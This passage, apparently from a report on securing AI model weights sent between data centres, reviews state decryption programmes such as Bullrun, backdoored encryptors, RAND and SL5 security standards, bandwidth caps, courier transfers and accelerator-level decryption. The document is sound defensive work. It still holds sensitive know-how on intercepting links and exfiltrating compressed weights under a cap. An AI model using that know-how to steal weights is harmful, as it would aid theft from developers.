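The NSA combined several of these methods in a programme called Bullrun. According to Ball and colleagues, the agency kept a database of keys for particular commercial products, which it could use to decrypt many intercepted messages automatically. If the right key was missing, a separate service tried to obtain it. The leaked documents don't show how the keys were obtained, but independent cryptographers thought the NSA probably stole many of them by hacking companies' servers.

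The NSA also worked to make products easier to break before customers bought them. This project, called Sigint Enabling, had a 2013 budget of $254.9 million, according to the Guardian. Ball and colleagues report that the NSA had found ways into some encryption chips, either with the makers' help or through existing flaws. The Intercept's *A Redaction Re-visited* (2016) reports that the agency targeted the two leading chips. In another case, an American manufacturer agreed to put a back door into equipment that a foreign intelligence target had ordered.

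By 2006, the NSA had broken the VPNs of three foreign airlines, a travel reservation system, a foreign government's nuclear department and another government's internet service. By 2010, GCHQ was decrypting the VPN traffic of 30 targets and wanted to add 300 more. According to a 2010 memo, the agencies could now use vast amounts of encrypted data that they had previously thrown away. The NSA's rules allowed it to keep encrypted communications for as long as it was trying to decrypt them.

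The documents have limits as evidence. Agencies wrote some of them to justify their budgets or impress colleagues, so they had reason to stress their successes. The documents don't name the companies that cooperated, and the newspapers removed some details, so outsiders cannot tell which products were unsafe. They do show that the NSA still could not break some encryption. Snowden said that strong encryption works if engineers implement it properly, but that the NSA often gets around it by hacking a computer at one end.

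Few host states could run a programme like Bullrun. The NSA had influence over equipment makers partly because many of them were American. The UAE or Malaysia would find it much harder to make an American company weaken an encryptor, but either could record the traffic and ask an intelligence partner for help with the key.

### Why not steal the weights directly?

When the keys and the weights are on the same system, an attacker who can steal the keys can often steal the unencrypted weights too, and so probably has little reason to record traffic on a cable. For example, an intruder who controls the server that sends the model can read the file there.

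A 2014 theft from the American hospital group Community Health Systems supports the sceptic. According to the security company TrustedSec, intruders used Heartbleed to get passwords from a Juniper device, then logged in through the group's VPN. They took the records of 4.5 million patients without needing to decrypt any intercepted traffic.

But a model can be much harder to extract than its key, even when both are on the same machine. Collecting the trillion-parameter model's 2 TB of weights through Heartbleed would take at least 30 million replies of 64 kilobytes each, and in practice far more, since each reply contained whatever happened to be in that part of memory. For an attacker with a recording of the link, the private key alone could have been enough.

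The objection is weaker still when the keys and the stored model are on different devices. An inline encryptor holds the keys to the link but not the stored model. An intruder who controls one could try to copy the weights as they pass through, but would then have to send terabytes out of the site unnoticed. If a state is already recording the cable, the intruder only has to send out the session keys.

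In the Crypto AG and Juniper cases, the weakness came from the manufacturer, so an attacker who recorded the traffic did not need to enter a customer's network. Even a customer with excellent security at both sites could have been exposed. A customer could also be exposed when a carrier encrypts a leased wavelength and holds the keys, because the carrier's government may be able to demand them.

A country that the cable only passes through cannot send police into the data centre at either end, so the cable may be its best opportunity. A state that hosts one of the data centres could seize the machines, but probably only once, whereas recording the link and quietly obtaining a key would let it keep collecting new models.

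A state can also try both approaches. As a made-up example, if it has a 10% chance of stealing the weights from a server and an independent 5% chance of getting the keys to a recorded link, its overall chance of success is 14.5%. The link can therefore still be worth protecting when the server is the easier target.

Public evidence suggests that attacks on devices and servers are more common than recording an encrypted link and decrypting the traffic. Official bodies have counted thousands of compromised devices, and there is no public case of a company losing a very large file by the second method. However, a victim of such a theft would probably have nothing to report.

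### What the public cases leave out

The known cases are a poor guide to how often encryption fails, because agencies work hard to hide their successes. GCHQ warned in one document that the agencies could lose the ability to decrypt immediately if people learned the mere "fact of" decryption. Ball and colleagues also report that the NSA shared decrypted messages with other agencies only if it could have obtained the keys legally. The CIA ran Crypto AG for nearly 50 years before the full story came out, despite repeated suspicions about the company.

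Cases where encryption held are just as hard to count. If a state records a checkpoint and never manages to decrypt it, the developer doesn't learn of the interception and the state has no reason to announce its failure. Omitting these cases makes encryption look weaker than it is, but omitting secret decryptions has the opposite effect, and nobody outside the agencies knows which effect is larger.

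The known cases also overrepresent American and British agencies, whose documents leaked, and products that independent researchers could take apart. Checkoway and colleagues could buy a Juniper firewall and study years of its software. Far fewer people can examine a specialised encryptor sold only to governments and large companies, so a lack of published flaws in one is weak evidence that it is secure.

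## Expert standards: what defenders prescribe for transfers between sites

Security experts have written several sets of rules that apply to moving a model between sites. They agree that developers should encrypt the weights in transit, but disagree about whether a well-encrypted long-distance link is safe enough.

Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers can intercept traffic between data centres that train a model together, or place themselves between the two ends. Their draft offers only general remedies, such as authenticating every user and device, keeping data encrypted while processors work on it, and having a person approve critical actions. It contains no specific rules for links between sites. NIST took comments on the draft until 25 September 2026 and intends it as groundwork for later guidelines, so more detailed rules may follow.

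### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 benchmarks are cumulative, so each level includes everything below it.

| Level | What it adds for weights that leave a system |
|---|---|
| SL1 | At least 128-bit encryption on untrusted networks, as a best effort |
| SL2 | No unencrypted weights on public or unencrypted channels; 256-bit encryption in storage, with the keys in a dedicated management system |
| SL3 | Several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy; only 20 people can make copies; two independent security layers |
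| SL4 | Hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Complete network isolation for weights not in production use; no back-up way to recover keys; eight independent layers |

The approval rule at SL3 targets insiders. It makes sending a model to a new data centre an exceptional event that the developer records and monitors. SL3 also bars third-party services from accessing the weights. Read strictly, this would stop a developer from relying on a carrier to encrypt them.

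RAND counts security layers as independent only if each would hold after all the others had failed. Two encryptors with separate keys could count as two layers against someone tapping a cable, but neither would protect the file from an intruder on the server that sends it.

### The NSA's two tunnels

The NSA allows US agencies to send classified data over networks they don't trust. NSA's *Capability Packages* lists the approved designs in its Commercial Solutions for Classified programme, which builds secure systems from products anyone can buy. One of these designs, the Multi-Site Connectivity package, connects sites that handle information at the same security level. The approved version dates from March 2023.

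At the sending site, one device encrypts the data and a second device encrypts the result. The receiving site removes the two layers in reverse order. Each layer can use IPsec or MACsec, but the two must be independent. The accompanying rules also require separate systems to issue identity certificates for the inner and outer layers, so an attacker who takes over one system can't impersonate both devices.

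The NSA calls this approach the Rule of Two. It assumes that any commercial product may contain an undiscovered flaw. Suppose a state has a 5% chance of breaking each encryptor. If the failures are independent, it has a 0.25% chance of breaking both. But if a fifth of the failures come from something the devices share, such as a chip, a software library or an administrator, the chance rises to just over 1%. Buying two brands is therefore not enough if they share components or an administrator.

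The programme also covers the threat from quantum computers. Agencies can install a secret key at both ends, and the NSA's rules for IPsec call for a method that mixes this key into the session keys. As the Juniper case showed, IKEv2 does not mix in such a key by default.

An AI developer could copy this design but couldn't check the reasoning behind it, because the NSA classifies the risk assessment it prepares for each package. Outsiders therefore don't know how much risk the agency accepted or which attacks it considered.

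### What the draft SL5 standard requires

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed rules written for AI developers. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in 2025 that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1, published in March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised hardware, and the task force expects to revise it substantially.

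The draft describes an isolated network, the SL5 Network, for developing, training and using a developer's most sensitive models. It may span several sites but has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Weight Enclaves within the network hold the systems that work directly with the weights.

| Requirement | Main threat it addresses |
|---|---|
| Two inline encryptors from different manufacturers, in series, on every link between facilities | A flaw in one maker's product |
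| FIPS 140-3 Level 3 validation for each encryptor | Weak or tampered-with encryption hardware |
| A physically protected line for enclave traffic that leaves the secure area, even if it is encrypted | Someone reaching the line |
| Each Weight Enclave in a single facility, with no direct network connection to another | Interception or theft over a link between enclaves |
| A hardware cap on data leaving an enclave | An intruder sending the weights out |
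| Encrypted physical media for transfers too large for the cap | Large transfers over a network |

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for testing encryption modules. It has four levels, and one requirement of Level 3 is that a module erase its secret keys if someone opens its cover. Certification reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk of a bad product, as Juniper's certified firewalls showed. Thiergart and colleagues note that government contractors can get encryptors that the NSA has certified to a higher standard, Type 1. They leave open whether Level 3 is enough against the most capable states.

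With two encryptors in series, a failure in either one can also cut the connection if each is set to block all traffic when it fails, which is the safe choice. The draft lists the design of suitable backups as another open question.

The two encryptors protect code, research data, the models' answers and the network's other traffic, but not the weights, which stay in their enclave or travel between enclaves on physical media. A developer that sent its model through two encryptors would satisfy the NSA's design but break the rules of the SL5 draft.

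The ban on outside connections would also prevent an overseas data centre that serves customers over the internet from joining the SL5 Network. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a laboratory that is close to automating its own research and earns more from using its models internally than from selling access to them. The most common reason to send weights abroad is to serve customers there, and for that purpose the draft provides useful components but not a complete design.

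### A protected line across an ocean

Thiergart and colleagues take their rule for protected lines from a US government standard. These lines run through hardened conduit or have alarms that detect interference. Ordinary government facilities for highly classified information need them only for unencrypted traffic. The SL5 draft also requires them for encrypted enclave traffic, including traffic between neighbouring buildings.

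Nobody could protect an ocean cable this way. The owner can't patrol thousands of kilometres of it, and nobody has shown that sensors could detect a careful tap there. An alarm is also of little use unless someone can respond. The draft requires guards to reach an alarm inside a secure facility within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its secrets, but a ship could take days to reach the middle of the Atlantic.

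A hardened conduit at the landing station wouldn't keep out a host state with the legal authority to open it. A developer could build a protected line between two buildings on one campus, but it has to rely on encryption for a link between continents.

The draft is less clear about the models' answers, which start inside an enclave and may cross to a distant office. If the answers still count as enclave traffic, the rule would forbid the distant sites that the draft elsewhere allows. Thiergart and colleagues probably intend the rule to apply only until the answers enter the wider network, where the two encryptors protect them.

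### Two reasons to distrust the link

Thiergart and colleagues ask whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state, even with several validated encryptors in series. The NSA has in effect answered yes for classified information. Their different conclusions need explaining, because the draft takes its two-encryptor rule from the NSA and both bodies have to plan for the most capable states.

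Much of the difference comes from the threats each is meant to address. The NSA's package addresses an outsider who reads the traffic, and two layers of sound encryption are a strong defence against that. The SL5 draft also addresses an intruder who has already reached the weights and needs to get them out. Encryption doesn't stop this intruder, because the encryptors will protect stolen weights as well as legitimate traffic, and anyone monitoring the line outside won't be able to tell the two apart.

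The intruder still needs someone to receive the weights, because the encrypted tunnel leads only to the developer's other site. The recipient could be an accomplice there, or a state that records the cable's traffic and has the encryptors' keys. The state hosting an offshore site is unusually well placed to use either method, so a fast link to that site is more dangerous than one between two domestic sites.

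The two bodies also rely on different kinds of assurance. Agencies that use the NSA's package choose from approved products, follow its configuration rules and employ staff with security clearances. Under the SL5 draft, a company's own security chief would certify its facilities. Thiergart and colleagues question whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance, and whether a private company can vet its staff well enough.

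The draft doesn't discuss another difference, which is how much a brief failure would expose. A state that could read a classified network for 40 seconds would get whatever happened to be passing. In the same 40 seconds, a 400 Gb/s link could carry all 2 TB of the trillion-parameter model's weights.

Neither Thiergart and colleagues nor the NSA has published enough to settle whether two well-run encryptors are sufficient. Thiergart and colleagues don't describe an attack that defeats them, and they invite others to supply the analysis. The NSA's evidence is classified. But the NSA allows US government secrets to travel this way, which is better evidence than a doubt unsupported by a specific attack. The rule against sending weights over a link is therefore better justified by the danger from intruders than by the danger from eavesdroppers.

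A developer that is only delivering a finished model may be able to keep the link physically disconnected and connect it for a single transfer that several people have approved, as RAND's SL3 requires for any full copy. An intruder would then have a few minutes to act instead of a year. This would not work for joint training, which needs the link open throughout the run.

### How low to set the cap

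The outbound cap relies on the size of the weights. If a model is far larger than anything the enclave needs to send out, the developer can set a cap that allows normal work but makes theft take years. The cap has to be in hardware, because an intruder who controls the software could remove a software cap. RAND suggests cables with limited bandwidth.

RAND's example limit for SL4 is a total output of 5% of the size of the weights per year. For the trillion-parameter model, that is 100 GB a year, or an average of about 25 kilobits a second. At that rate, a thief would need 20 years to copy the whole model.

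A thief who compressed the weights first would need less time. RAND recommends assuming that a thief will take only 4 bits per weight, which would reduce the 20 years to five, and allowing a large safety margin beyond that. Brown and colleagues later compressed a small model to 1.15 bits per weight with little damage. If their method worked equally well on the trillion-parameter model, a thief could extract the weights in about 17 months under the 5% cap. RAND acknowledges that the right threshold needs more research, and the SL5 draft leaves the number to each organisation.

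A lower cap would be safer but would leave less capacity for legitimate work. At about four bytes per token of text, 25 kilobits a second is roughly 800 tokens a second for the entire site. That could support a team of researchers but not a popular commercial service. Some of the experts RAND interviewed considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely restrict legitimate use.

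Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to work within a cap. Systems that need a lot of data from the model can go inside the enclave. The enclave can combine results before sending them out, or remove the model's intermediate reasoning and send only the final answer. A capable model could also write a high-level plan for an experiment, which less sensitive models outside the enclave would then carry out.

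Even with these methods, sending the weights themselves would take too long. The 15 GB update that Miahi and Belilovsky's compression might produce for the trillion-parameter model would take 55 days to send at 25 kilobits a second.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a different kind of hardware limit, the data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction. On a line into an overseas site, a diode could let new weights in without giving an intruder a way to send them back out. The diode wouldn't stop a state from copying the encrypted traffic in transit. The site would also need a separate outgoing path for the model's answers, with its own protection.

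The proposal combines diodes, strict separation between parts of the system, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as designed. RAND considered SL5 unachievable in 2024, but now argues that developers can use proven technology to build SL5 centres for running finished models. These centres have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

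### Sending the weights by courier

Under the SL5 draft, a transfer too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. This is less of a step backwards than it sounds, because a small package can hold a great deal of data. A courier who delivered one full 14 TB checkpoint every day would provide an average speed of about 1.3 Gb/s:

(14 × 10¹² bytes × 8) / 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10⁹ bits a second

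However, the average doesn't show the delay before data arrives. A network starts delivering data within a fraction of a second, while a courier delivers everything at once after a day or more. How much this delay matters depends on what the developer is doing.

| Purpose | Data to carry | Effect of a one-day journey |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering a new model | 2 TB per release | The launch waits a day |
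| Backing up a training run | 14 TB a day | The second site is always a day behind |
| Low-communication training | 4 TB from each site per round | About one round a day |
| Exchanging gradients at every step | 4 TB from each site per step | 90,000 steps would take 246 years |

Delivering a finished model by courier is therefore practical. A developer that releases a new version every few months can wait a day for it to arrive. An urgent correction is harder to handle this way, because a developer that found a dangerous fault might have to shut down the overseas model until the replacement arrived.

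Joint training is much less certain. If the trillion-parameter model's 90,000 steps took 90 days, a daily exchange would mean one round every 1,000 steps, twice the interval that Douillard and colleagues used. Larger intervals may be workable, but the delay while the drives travel is a bigger problem. If the sites waited a day after each round, the 90-day run would take 180 days. If they kept training, each site would have to merge an update that was 1,000 steps old. In INTELLECT-1, by comparison, exchanges took a few minutes. Thiergart and colleagues mention reinforcement learning with daily exchanges by physical media, but they call this speculative and accept that training across distant sites may prove infeasible under their rule.

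Sending a checkpoint by courier on encrypted drives avoids the landing stations, carriers and countries that a cable passes through. On a direct flight, the drives cross only two borders. But border officers can inspect or confiscate them, and the host state controls the arrival. RAND cites the case of a NASA scientist whom US border officers detained until he unlocked his phone. A courier without the key can't be forced to unlock the drives, so the developer should send the key by another route.

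If the host state seizes an encrypted drive, it gets a copy it can't read without the key, much as it would from tapping a cable. The developer will notice a missing drive, though it might not notice a tap. If the state hasn't already obtained the key, the developer can then destroy it at both ends and send the model again under a new one. An accidental loss calls for the same response. Repeated seizures could keep a model out of the country altogether, although a state that wanted the data centre's business would have little reason to seize drives openly.

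A drive that disappears and comes back an hour later may be more dangerous than one that never returns. The NSA warns that its rules for stored data can protect the secrecy of a device outside its owner's control, but not its integrity. It therefore requires organisations to decide in advance when they will treat a device as lost. An AI developer should probably treat a drive as lost if customs officers have taken it into another room. A signature on the checkpoint would reveal altered weights, but not altered electronics in the drive.

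This is a serious risk because the drive is going to an isolated network, and attackers have used portable media to get into such networks before. RAND cites a press report that Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, entered on a USB device carried by a mechanic. At SL4, RAND bans USB sticks and other digital devices from the area around the weights. A developer that follows the SL5 draft has to exempt its own delivery drives from this ban. It could reduce the danger by reading each drive on a separate machine and passing only the verified file through a one-way connection.

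### Decrypting only inside the accelerator

The overseas site has to decrypt the weights whether they arrive by cable or courier. Thiergart and colleagues want this to happen only inside the accelerator that runs the model. The server around it and the server's operators would then handle only encrypted data.

In outline, the manufacturer would build a secret identity key into each accelerator. Before sending anything sensitive, the developer would verify the accelerator's identity and firmware, a process called remote attestation. If the check succeeds, the developer would release the model's key in a form that only that accelerator can open. The accelerator would block the server from the relevant part of its memory and then decrypt the weights. It would run only code that the developer has signed, and encrypt any sensitive output before the server can access that memory again.

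A state that recorded the cable's traffic and broke both link encryptors would still have only encrypted weights, as would a state that compromised the server. The large models that matter most run on many accelerators at once, so the draft also requires encrypting the connections between chips.

Current products fall short of this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation and code checking on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on a protected area in the server's main processor, so an attacker who compromises that processor may bypass both. They also note that the threat models for commercial products exclude physical attacks. This omission is serious for an offshore site, because the host state can seize the hardware and examine it in a laboratory. RAND's SL4 requires protection against physical attacks, and in 2024 RAND noted that accelerators did not yet provide it.

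Even with signed code, a compromised server might also reveal the weights by running permitted operations in an unexpected order, though each operation is harmless by itself. The accelerator could prevent this by checking the whole sequence. Thiergart and colleagues cite Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024 that does this without trusting the server's processor. Another possible defence is to merge many small operations into a few larger ones that the developer has tested thoroughly.

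These features take years to design into a chip, so developers have to press manufacturers well before the features are needed. Developers must also trust the manufacturer, because a back door added during production could defeat every later check, and whoever controls the manufacturer's signing key could approve malicious firmware.

### What laboratories have said about their own transfers

The leading laboratories have disclosed little about how they protect weights between sites. In May 2024, OpenAI called for accelerators that keep weights encrypted until they reach the chip. A year later, Anthropic said it had begun to limit the rate at which data could leave the systems that hold its weights. Both approaches correspond to measures in RAND's SL4, but they concern the computers at each end more than the link between them.

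Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft as a company that connects AI data centres with its own dedicated fibre. They describe the network's speed and freedom from congestion but not its encryption. Anthropic's January 2026 warning to the FCC about terminal equipment shows that the company has considered the risk to encrypted links, though it was commenting on industry practice, not its own.

The SL5 draft also acknowledges help from OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former security chief of Google DeepMind. The draft says that being listed does not mean endorsing all of its contents, and their help does not commit the three companies to following it. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the best current practices at leading AI developers do not reach SL5, and without a change of course, developers will probably automate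 AI research before they reach it.
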